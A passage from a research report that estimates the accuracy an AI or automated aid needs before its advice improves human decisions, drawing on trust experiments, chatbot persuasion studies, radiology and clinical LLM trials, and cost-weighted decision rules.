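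If the aid's hit rate is 90%, it stops helping people when its false alarm rate reaches 52%, and if its hit rate is 60%, it stops helping at 28%. Both limits would change if events became rarer, or if more false alarms made people rely less on the aid when it is silent.

The evidence shows that two equally reliable aids can be on opposite sides of break-even, since a miss-prone alert might do no harm in a task where a false-alarm-prone one clearly does. It does not support separate break-even points for misses and false alarms that apply across tasks. Researchers could find the break-even combinations of hit rate and false alarm rate for a particular task by varying the two rates separately and including an unaided group.

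## Experiments that vary the accuracy of an AI model

To find a break-even point, researchers need to test aids of different accuracy and measure how well people do alone. In studies of AI models, participants often answer, see the model's answer and then answer again, so their first answers serve as the baseline. But most researchers who have varied a model's accuracy wanted to know whether people trust a model more when it is more accurate. They report how often people followed the model, and often leave out how many of the final answers were right.

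*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) began this line of work by telling people how accurate a model was and then showing them how well it did. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) used the same task with models that also reported their confidence. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) tried to make a stated accuracy easier to understand by using analogies. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) compared two levels of reliability in an uncrewed-vehicle task.

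| Paper | Task | People | Accuracy of the model | People alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Predict whether a speed dater wants to see their date again | 3,793 in three experiments | Stated: 50% to 95%, or not stated. Observed: 55%, 80% or 100% | Below 80% for 97% of people in the first experiment | Not reported |
| Rechkemmer and Yin | The same | 1,224 | Stated: 60% or 90%. Observed: 55% or 95% | 54% in the first half, 63% in the second | Not reported |
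| He and colleagues | Approve or reject loans | 281 | Stated: 75%, or not stated. Actual: 70% | 43% (20 other people) | 52% |
| Gegoff and colleagues | Choose one of two vehicles for a mission | 193 | 65% or 90% | No unaided condition | Hit rate of 88% or 93% |

These four papers all show how people react to what they learn about a model, which determines the acceptance rates a and b. None of them can locate a break-even point, because the first two measured trust and whether people followed the model's advice, He and colleagues tested only one level of actual accuracy, and Gegoff and colleagues, as they note, could not compare people with and without the aid.

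### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

In the first experiment by Yin and colleagues, all participants saw the same model predictions for the same 40 speed dates. The researchers told some participants that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and did not tell others its accuracy. The stated accuracies were true because the researchers had built four models that had those accuracies and made the same predictions for all 40 dates. Halfway through, a screen showed each participant their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80%.

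The researchers used two measures of how much people followed the model. The agreement fraction is the share of final predictions that match the model's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the model's answer. The switch fraction combines acceptance of good and bad advice, so it can rise because people accept more of either or both.

Before the halfway screen, people told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than the others did. Those told 60% or 70% behaved much like those told nothing about its accuracy. Stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in the switch fraction before the screen and about 1% after it. A bonus of ten cents for each right answer made no significant difference.

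People followed the model more after the screen than before it, even if they had expected 95% and saw 80%, probably because they compared the model with themselves. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model. That comparison is sensible, because for someone who can't tell good advice from bad, the break-even reliability is their own accuracy. The one exception was in the second experiment, where people who had heard 90% and then saw 55% did not follow the model more, even if they had scored below 55% themselves.

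In the third experiment, the model was right on 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 cases, and all participants then saw the same predictions for the other 20. Participants who had seen the model do better on the first 20 cases followed it more on the rest, whatever accuracy the researchers had stated.

Rechkemmer and Yin found the same when the model's accuracy in the first half was either 55% or 95%. In the second half, every participant's model was right on 16 of 20 cases. Higher accuracy in the first half raised the switch fraction by 0.75 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 for a higher stated accuracy. A higher stated accuracy increased switching only if the model had also done well in the first half. Participants did not switch more in the second half when the model was more confident. This is compatible with Li and Steyvers, who varied how well an AI's confidence separated its right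 answers from its wrong ones, because Rechkemmer and Yin varied how high the confidence was overall.

People who had seen the model perform poorly in the first half were too sceptical of it in the second, though they had no way of knowing that it had improved. Alone, they were right about 63% of the time, while the model was right 80% of the time. If the model's errors were independent of theirs, it was right in about 70% of the cases where they disagreed.

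Twenty cases are also too few to judge a model's accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time in the long run will usually get between 13 and 19 of 20 cases right, so one person could reasonably conclude that it is 65% accurate and another that it is 95% accurate. Both papers warn that people may put too much weight on such short records.

The first half of Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment could have been a good test of break-even. People were right 54% of the time on their own, and half of them worked with a model that was right 55% of the time. Because the model was about as accurate as they were, any gain or loss would depend on whether they could tell its good advice from its bad. The researchers recorded every initial and final prediction, but in the paper they reported accuracy only for the initial ones.

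### Explaining the accuracy or the advice

People in these experiments underused good models. To test whether this was because they found percentages hard to interpret, He and colleagues had participants decide on ten loan applications, see an AI's advice and decide again. One group saw only the advice. A second group also learned that the AI was 75% accurate, and a third got both that figure and an analogy, for example that the AI was about as accurate as a five-day weather forecast.

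Neither the percentage nor the analogy changed how often people followed the AI. Final accuracy was 54% with the advice alone, 55% with the percentage and 48% with the analogy, a significant drop. He and colleagues suspect that people underused the AI because they overestimated their own skill, which a clearer percentage would not correct. A second study with 248 people also found no benefit from analogies.

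The AI was right on seven of the ten applications, exactly the supposed 70% threshold, but it still seems to have helped. In a pilot study, 20 people who judged the same applications without advice were right 43% of the time, nine points below the average in the main study. They scored worse than chance because the researchers had deliberately included misleading cases, which left many errors for the AI's advice to correct.

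Gegoff and colleagues varied an aid's reliability and explained the advice itself. The aid, called the Recommender, proposed one of two vehicles for each of 120 missions, and participants accepted its plan or chose the other vehicle. They also judged whether the aid had used accurate information. After each mission they learned whether they had been right.

The reliability figures, 65% and 90%, understate how often the proposed plan was right. The researchers counted the aid as reliable on a mission only if both its plan and its information were correct, and it sometimes reached the right plan from wrong information. Their hit rate is similarly strict, since a hit required accepting a right plan and judging the information correctly.

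With the less reliable aid, people scored fewer hits and took longer to reach correct decisions (17.2 seconds compared with 14.3). When the display also showed how the aid had calculated its scores, hits no longer depended significantly on reliability. But people with this fuller display accepted 35% of the better aid's wrong plans, compared with 24% of the worse aid's. This is direct evidence that b can change with an aid's reliability.

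### Language models that argue for wrong answers

The models in the speed-dating and loan experiments gave a one-word verdict, but a chatbot can argue for its answer, respond to objections and sound equally sure whether it is right or wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot is always right, right half the time or always wrong.

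Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. In the first two experiments, they got about 49% right. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an adviser and could change their answers. In most conditions the adviser was a language model, GPT-4.5 or later GPT-5, which the researchers instructed to argue as persuasively as possible for an assigned answer, whether or not it was correct. Participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct.

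The first four conversations established the model's track record. In the fifth, the model always argued against the participant's first answer, so the share of participants it persuaded shows how much the track record mattered. The experiments differed in how sure participants were about the fifth question and in whether they learned the right answer after each conversation.

| Experiment | People's view on the fifth question | Right answer shown after each conversation? | Won over, if the model had always been right | Won over, if right half the time | Won over, if always wrong |
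|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 people) | Sure, and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (97 people) | Sure, and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 (140 people) | Sure, and right half the time | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

People discounted a poor model only if they learned the right answers. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The third experiment gives the strongest evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. In the first two, the groups with and without feedback took part at different times.

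Even with feedback, people who were unsure of the answer accepted the model's answer 61% of the time when it had just been wrong four times. They had little accuracy to lose, since their own first answers to these questions were right only about half the time. On the fifth question in the first experiment, their accuracy was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it, while their confidence rose from 21% to 76%. Measuring accuracy alone would show almost no harm here, even though people had become much more confident in answers that were no better.

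In the third experiment, everyone first answered the fifth question correctly, and the AI then always argued for the wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 71%. This average includes people who saw only a one-line hint from the AI naming an answer. Of those people, 17% switched to the wrong answer, compared with 42% of people who had a conversation with the AI.

In the fourth experiment, some advisers were other participants. A good track record made the language model much more persuasive but made little difference for the human advisers, who persuaded 51% of people after being right every time and 45% after being right half the time. People accepted 65% of the humans' true claims and 33% of their false ones, compared with 78% and 63% for the language model. The gap between true and false claims was smaller for the model, but not significantly, so this is only weak evidence that fluent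 argument makes bad advice harder to recognise.

Jones and colleagues instructed their models to defend false answers and allowed them to make up facts. Ordinary chatbots have no such instructions and may abandon a wrong answer when questioned. The experiments are therefore closer to a worst case for a model of a given accuracy.

### How quickly people discount a poor model

Jones and colleagues tracked how often the model persuaded people in each of the first four conversations, counting only those in which it disagreed with them. In the first experiment, this rate fell from 77% in the first conversation to 54% in the fourth for the model that was right half the time, and from 56% to 35% for the model that was always wrong. People had received feedback only three times before the fourth conversation, so they learned fairly quickly, though far from completely.

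Most people accepted advice from the model that was always right from the start, and acceptance rose from 80% to 95%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models tends to start high and fall when people see errors. If so, people who use a new AI model for questions they can't check will probably keep trusting it about as much as they did at first.

People learned to ignore bare hints more easily than conversations. In the third experiment, acceptance of hints that were always wrong fell from 29% to 4% when people got feedback. For conversations, it fell from 61% to 42%, a change that was not statistically significant. Each group was small, and the researchers found no significant difference in how much a good record helped the two kinds of advice.

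People can also notice a model's errors without changing what they do. In the second experiment, participants who got no feedback still rated the always-correct model as wrong less often (an average of 3.0 on a seven-point scale) than the other two (4.0), but they accepted its advice on the last question no more often. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) separates three ways learning can fail: people's stated belief about the AI does not change, it changes too little, or it changes but their use of the AI does not. The second experiment looks like the third kind of failure. In such a case, a warning about the model's accuracy would do little good, because people already suspect the problem.

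Experience can teach people more than a single accuracy figure. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants repeatedly predicted whether an AI's answer was right, using only the confidence it reported. Their predictions improved even when the researchers had reversed the confidence, so that higher values meant lower accuracy. But this was their only task, and people may learn more slowly when they also have their own opinion on a question and a chatbot is arguing against it.

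### Where the break-even point lies in these experiments

Jones and colleagues do not calculate a break-even reliability, but their acceptance rates make it possible to estimate one. They chose the questions for discussion so that half of each person's first answers were right, which sets h at 50%. The second experiment is the most suitable, because without feedback people's readiness to accept advice stayed about the same throughout. When the model disagreed with them in the first four conversations, people accepted 83% of its advice if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. The acceptance-rate formula then gives:

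r* ÷ (1 − r*) = (0.50 ÷ 0.50) × (0.53 ÷ 0.83) ≈ 0.64

so r* is about 0.39. The people without feedback in the third experiment accepted 81% of right advice and 48% of wrong advice in conversation, which gives 0.37.

Both estimates are for questions people felt sure about. In the last conversation of the first experiment, when people were unsure, they accepted 76% of true claims and 82% of false ones. The difference could easily be due to chance. These rates give an r* of about 0.52, close to the blind follower's 0.50. People seem to need some knowledge of a subject to recognise a bad argument about it.

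These low figures come from people who did no better alone than a coin toss, so they do not mean that a language model that is wrong 60% of the time is a useful adviser. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone, and who accepts good and bad advice at the rates from the second experiment, would need a model that is right about 72% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because in all four experiments people who were surer of their first answers were harder to persuade.

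Several other recent experiments measured accuracy with and without an AI but at only one level of AI accuracy. In one of them, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with help from AIs. Alone, they got slightly more than a third right. A randomly chosen AI got a little over half right, well below 70%, yet the teams reached 81.7%. People could compare the answers of two AIs, which gave them more information than a single aid would. Even so, picking the better AI on every question would have scored only about 75%, so people did more than choose between the AIs' answers.

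Gains are less surprising when the model is more accurate. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), a language model that was right 75% of the time raised people's accuracy from about 56% to 69%. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), the AI was right 85% of the time, more often than any of the workers it advised, and every worker gained from it. Workers gained less when other people could see how much they relied on it. We can't tell from either result how much less accurate the AI could have been before it stopped helping.

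Splitting the results by whether the advice was right gives a better idea of that. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did so for 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. Seeing the model's suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When it was wrong, people adopted its suggestion 61% of the time, but their accuracy still rose by 5.3 points, which was not significant. Because wrong advice caused no measurable loss, a break-even point cannot be calculated from these data.

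This is probably because people would have gotten most of those questions wrong anyway. Even those who rejected the wrong suggestion were right only 28.9% of the time. If two AIs are equally accurate, the one that fails on questions its users would also get wrong does much less harm than the one that fails on questions they would get right.

*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming in a face matching task* reports an experiment in which people's performance was 29.2% lower when the AI's prediction was wrong than when it was right. This gap shows how strongly the AI influenced people, but without an unaided baseline, it can't be divided into a gain from right advice and a loss from wrong advice.

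The same problem arises when researchers compare a good model with a poor one. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports an experiment on detecting lies. The score is the chance of rating a random lie as more suspicious than a random truth, so guessing scores 0.5. One model scored 0.90 and the other 0.54. People scored 0.76 with advice from the good model and 0.57 with advice from the poor one. A score of 0.57 is only slightly better than guessing, but the poor model harmed people only if they would have scored higher without it.

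### Weaker and stronger AIs across many experiments

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, with 370 effect sizes, covers far more tasks than any of these experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but not better than whichever of the people or the AI was better alone. The pair tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, and better than either alone when the people were better than the AI.

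Because an AI that was less accurate than its users still improved their decisions on average, the average break-even reliability in those experiments must have been below the users' own accuracy. The acceptance-rate formula predicts this for people who accept good advice more readily than bad. Li and Steyvers's least accurate AI is an extreme example of this.

But this comparison only separates AIs that are better than their users from those that are worse. It groups an AI that trails its users by two points with one that trails them by thirty, so the average does not show how far behind an AI can be before it does harm. The researchers also did not randomly assign tasks to people who were better or worse than the AI. People who outperform an AI at a task may also be unusually good at spotting its mistakes, so a weak AI that helps them might still harm people who know less.

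## What right and wrong AI advice each do to professional decisions

Most experiments with doctors test only one AI model, so they can't directly show how the value of AI advice changes with its accuracy. Researchers can still estimate a break-even reliability if they measure doctors' accuracy separately with right advice, wrong advice and no advice, because a more or less accurate AI would only change the mix of right and wrong advice. The estimate is r* = L ÷ (G + L), where G is the gain in doctors' accuracy from right advice and L is the loss from wrong advice.

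This calculation requires the unaided figure and assumes that doctors would treat each piece of advice the same way if the AI erred more or less often.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort decisions into eight patterns, according to whether the clinician's first judgment, the AI's advice and the final decision were each right or wrong. In the most obvious patterns, right advice corrects a wrong judgment or wrong advice overturns a right one. But people also sometimes drop a right answer that the AI supports, or switch to the right answer after wrong advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) found both in about 1,030 decisions about a disease of the oesophagus. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a right answer that the AI agreed with. G and L therefore have to be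 net changes that count switches in both directions.

Few studies report enough data to calculate the separate effects of right and wrong advice. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each, of which only 13 separated right advice from wrong.

### A biased model in hospital diagnosis

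Some of the clearest figures come from *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read written cases about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. About half also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

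Clinicians were 73.0% accurate without AI. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. If the standard model's predictions stand for right advice and the biased model's for wrong advice, r* is 11.3 ÷ 14.2, or 0.80. For clinicians who saw explanations, the gain was 4.4 points and the loss was 9.1, which gives an r* of 0.67. The explanations may not have caused that difference, because their effect on the loss was not significant.

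An r* of 0.80 is higher than the clinicians' own accuracy, so by the acceptance-rate formula they accepted bad advice more readily than good. However, if the standard model made some errors, right advice was worth more than 2.9 points and r* was lower. If some of the biased model's predictions were right, the loss from wrong advice was larger and r* was higher.

### Radiologists and experience

In the best-known study of wrong advice in radiology, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. An AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. As *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out, the system was simulated, so the researchers chose its errors. The study had no group that rated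 mammograms without the AI's suggestions.

| Radiologists' experience | Right with right advice | Right with wrong advice | Right overall on the 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column averages the first two, weighted by the number of right and wrong suggestions. The AI was right on 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. It therefore helped the inexperienced radiologists only if they would have rated fewer than 62% correctly without it, and the very experienced ones only if they would have rated fewer than 71% correctly. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, notes that the researchers did not measure how the radiologists performed without the AI.

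Experience also protected readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, the share of "unremarkable" ratings fell from 63% without AI to 23% with it among inexperienced readers, and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers. It stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

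A commercial mammography AI with natural errors produced mixed results. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten readers judged 60 cases alone and again with the AI six weeks later. Of the cancers the AI missed, readers caught 71% alone and 39% with the AI. But of the healthy breasts it falsely marked, they correctly cleared 21% alone and 39% with the AI.

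So one kind of wrong advice helped readers. The AI scored each marked area from 0 to 100 and displayed scores of 10 or more, so a low score may have reassured readers about something they already found suspicious. In one healthy case, where the three marks scored 35%, 35% and 10%, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the AI and two did with it. A single figure for the loss from wrong advice would be misleading here because it would average a large loss with a sizeable gain.

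In the largest of these radiology experiments, reported in 2023 by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz, radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the data for all 227 radiologists and 15 kinds of finding. AI raised average accuracy only slightly, from 90.09% to 90.61%, which means about 5% fewer errors. These averages can't be used to calculate a break-even reliability because they combine cases the AI got right with cases it got wrong.

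A small average effect can hide larger effects on individuals. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for such effects among 140 of the radiologists. They measured how far each radiologist's stated probability was from the reference probability, and found that unaided performance did not consistently predict who benefited. Jackson and colleagues count this study among those in which wrong advice made performance worse.

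Martin used right-or-wrong accuracy instead, and also considered how closely radiologists' average confidence matched their accuracy. With the other measure held constant, radiologists who were one standard deviation more accurate gained 0.69 points less from the AI, and those whose confidence was one standard deviation better matched gained 0.49 points more. This fits the idea that to use advice well, people need to know when they are likely to be wrong. But these are correlations, and don't show that training people to match their confidence to their accuracy would help.

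### Language models that advise doctors

A language model can give reasons for a diagnosis, which might make its errors either easier to spot or more persuasive. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

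Doctors given error-free ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in three vignettes scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If all of it came from those three vignettes, wrong advice lowered scores on them by about 28 points compared with right advice. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the recommendations was probably larger.

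The trial had no group without AI, and a related trial cannot serve as the baseline because its cases or participants were probably different. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, doctors scored 42.6% with conventional resources and 71.4% when they could also use a language model. Doctors in the first trial would still have scored about 57% on the flawed vignettes, so using 42.6% as their baseline would imply that even wrong advice was better than none.

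Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, solved the baseline problem. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an assistant built on GPT-4o listened. The doctors could see its suggested diagnoses in 140 consultations but not in the other 120. The researchers therefore knew how doctors did without help, both on the cases where the AI was right and on those where it was wrong. The wrong suggestions were the AI's own errors, not ones planted by the researchers.

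The table shows how often the doctor's first diagnosis was right. The second row comes from subtracting published counts.

| | Suggestions hidden | Suggestions shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) | +18 points |
| AI wrong | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) | −18 points |

The gain and the loss are almost equal, so r* is about 0.51. The AI was right in 62% of consultations, below the supposed 70% threshold but above this estimate. Doctors' first diagnoses were right slightly more often with the AI (56%) than without it (51%), but the difference was not significant. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the share of consultations in which at least one was right rose significantly, from 65% to 75%. Listing several diagnoses lets a doctor add the AI's suggestion without giving up their own, which makes wrong advice less harmful.

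Researchers shouldn't attribute every shared error to the AI, because doctors sometimes make the same error without seeing its suggestion. When the AI was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 57% of the time, compared with 40% for doctors who couldn't see it, so most of the shared errors would probably have happened anyway.

The assistant seemed to help greatly in the hardest quarter of cases (44 points) and do harm in the easiest quarter (8 points). These figures probably exaggerate the contrast, because the researchers ranked cases by how unaided doctors did in the same experiment. If those doctors happened to do badly on a case, it was counted as hard, and the AI then appeared to help with it. Martin avoided this problem by measuring each radiologist's ability on other cases. The authors' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

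Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared three ways of presenting advice from GPT-4. They gave 20 cases each to 101 US radiologists, 24 of whom had no AI. The table gives ranges because the researchers reported separate figures for right and wrong explanations.

| Form of advice | AI's first answer right | Change from no AI | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
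|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points, not significant | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% | +2.5 points, not significant | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning did follow wrong advice less often than those who saw the list of diagnoses, but about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. The advice with reasoning was also right more often than the other two versions. It no longer had a significant advantage when the researchers kept only cases on which all three versions were right or all three were wrong.

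In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), doctors' answers often stayed the same or got worse after they saw a biased response from a model, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect.

The three accuracy levels in the table can't show where the break-even point is, because the form of the advice changed along with its accuracy. The 65% accurate version did no measurable harm, but the uncertainty ranges from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 9.

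Wrong advice almost never turned a right answer wrong in a trial by Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. The 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, worked on difficult written cases and could give up to three diagnoses. The 53 in the AI group answered first, then saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answer. They corrected 85 of 178 wrong answers after right suggestions and changed only one of 69 right answers to a wrong one after wrong suggestions.

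That loss rate looks too low. About a quarter of the AI group's first answers were right, which suggests that the 69 are all of those answers, including those where GPT-5 was also right. The estimate of r* depends on how many answers came with wrong advice, but any number that fits the other figures puts r* at about 0.1 or lower.

The baseline is also doubtful, because the AI group was right on 25% of cases before seeing advice, while the group without AI was right on 37%. Some participants may have put less effort into a first answer when they knew help was coming. Compared with the group without AI, the AI's benefit was 20 percentage points, not 32.

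### Estimates side by side

The break-even figures below are this report's own estimates. The ranges in brackets are rough 95% intervals and are probably too narrow, because they don't account for each clinician having judged several cases.

| Study | Accuracy without advice | Gain from right advice (G) | Loss from wrong advice (L) | Estimated r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, no explanations | 73% | 2.9 points | 11.3 points | 0.80 (0.6–0.9) |
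| Jabbour and colleagues, explanations | 73% | 4.4 points | 9.1 points | 0.67 (0.5–0.8) |
| Cusacovich and colleagues, first diagnosis | 51% | 18 points | 18 points | 0.51 (0.2–0.8) |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, up to three diagnoses | 25% | 35–48 points | 1–4 points | About 0.1 or lower |

The estimates rise with clinicians' own accuracy, as the acceptance-rate formula predicts. But three experiments are too few to establish that pattern, and they differed in how they scored answers and how they generated the wrong advice.

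Planted errors can raise the estimate of r* because they may fall more often than natural errors on cases that doctors would have got right on their own. In the Spanish experiment, doctors without help were right on 64% of the cases the AI got right but only 30% of those it got wrong, so they had less to lose from its errors. If the errors had fallen on cases at random and doctors had accepted advice at the same rates, r* would have been about 0.56 instead of 0.51. A planted error may also be more or less convincing than a natural one. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 12 used simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled.

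Participants also had little time to learn how good the advice was. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians saw only six cases with AI, and Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists began with ten right suggestions in a row, which gave them a reason to trust the later ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used an AI in practice to look for blood clots in the lungs on more than 100,000 scans. They rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Short experiments may therefore understate how often experienced users accept AI advice. But the rejection figures don't separate right findings from wrong ones, so they can't show which way r* moved.

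Only two of the studies in Jackson and colleagues' review took place in real clinical settings. A doctor reading a vignette has no other patients waiting and can't harm anyone by being wrong. In a clinic, time pressure could leave doctors less opportunity to check advice, but responsibility for a patient could make them check it more carefully. They can also order tests or ask a colleague, which may catch a wrong diagnosis before it affects treatment. The break-even point could therefore be higher or lower in clinics than in vignette studies.

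## Unequal costs of errors and the use of a fixed accuracy rule

Percent correct counts a missed cancer and a needless biopsy equally, so a break-even reliability calculated from it also treats them as equally serious. When one kind of error does more harm than the other, the break-even point can change substantially.

### When an alert is worth acting on

Let C be the cost of acting on a false alarm and M the cost of ignoring a true event. Suppose someone gets an alert and knows nothing about the case except the alert's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of such alerts that are true. The expected costs are:

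- Acting: (1 − PPV) × C
- Ignoring: PPV × M

Acting is cheaper when PPV × M is larger than (1 − PPV) × C, which gives the rule:

PPV > C ÷ (C + M)

If both errors cost the same, more than half of the alerts have to be true. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives a medical example in which the costs are very different. A urologist might be willing to biopsy at most ten men to find one high-grade prostate cancer, which means accepting up to nine needless biopsies for each cancer found, so M = 9C and the threshold is 10%.

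Suppose a false alarm costs C and a missed event costs 9C. If an aid gives 100 alerts and only 20 are true, acting on all of them costs 80C, while ignoring all of them costs 20 × 9C, or 180C. The alerts are therefore well worth acting on, even though four out of five are false.

The rule also applies when the aid is silent. Relying on that silence is safe only if the chance of an event is then below C ÷ (C + M). Vickers and colleagues imagine 100 men with raised levels of PSA, a substance in the blood that can indicate prostate cancer, 25 of whom have a high-grade cancer. A new marker is high in 72 of the men, including 22 of those with high-grade cancer. The other three are among the 28 men with a low marker, whose risk is therefore 10.7%. A urologist with a 10% threshold should biopsy all 100 men, whether their marker is high or low.

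People may not do what is worthwhile under this rule. Wickens and Colcombe favour cutoffs that produce more false alarms than misses, because misses usually cost more and their student pilots did better with such an alert. However, 70% of that alert's warnings were true. Wickens and Colcombe advise caution about systems in which the figure is well below 50%, since frequent false alarms may make people respond slowly or stop responding. If people ignored a random half of the 100 alerts in the example, the cost would rise from 80C to 130C.

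### An aid that lowers both accuracy and cost

Suppose a person judges 1,000 cases, 100 of which are events, first without an aid and then with one that makes them more willing to report an event.

| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events caught | 60 | 80 |
| Events missed | 40 | 20 |
| False alarms | 45 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| Total cost if M = C | 85C | 110C |
| Total cost if M = 9C | 405C | 270C |

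The aid prevents 20 misses but adds 45 false alarms, so the person makes 25 more errors with it. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the total cost still falls by a third. The aid lowers the total cost whenever a miss costs more than 2.25 times as much as a false alarm.

Rieger and colleagues' luggage experiment may be a real example. The aid made the novices less accurate but more willing to report a weapon, so they probably caught more weapons and stopped more harmless bags. An airport might well accept that tradeoff.

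Higher accuracy can also come with a higher cost. In the prostate example, doctors who biopsied only men with a high marker would make the right decision for 47 of the 100 men, compared with 25 if they biopsied everyone. But with M = 9C, using the marker costs 77C and biopsying everyone costs 75C.

To see how far the break-even reliability can move, suppose the person in the table always follows an aid that is equally accurate on events and non-events. Alone, their errors cost 40M + 45C. If they follow the aid, its errors cost (1 − r) × (100M + 900C). Setting these equal gives:

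| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Break-even reliability (r*) |
|---|---|
| One ninth as much | 95% |
| The same | 91.5% |
| 9 times as much | 77.5% |
| 19 times as much | 71% |

Working alone, this person misses 40% of events but wrongly reports only 5% of non-events, so the break-even point falls as misses become more harmful. It would rise for someone who rarely missed events but often reported non-events as events.

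### The cost of consulting an aid

Evidence that takes no time or attention to use can't make an ideal user worse off. But reading advice takes both, and an audible alarm interrupts people whether or not they wanted advice.

Let K be the cost of consulting the aid once and W the cost of a wrong answer. Imagine an ideal user who is right 75% of the time on every case, when each question has two possible answers and the aid gives only an answer. If the aid is less than 75% reliable and its errors are independent of theirs, this user will never change their mind because of it, so consulting it is a waste. If it is more reliable, they can follow it and raise their accuracy from h to r. Consulting it pays only if (r − h) × W is greater than K, so:

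r* = h + K ÷ W

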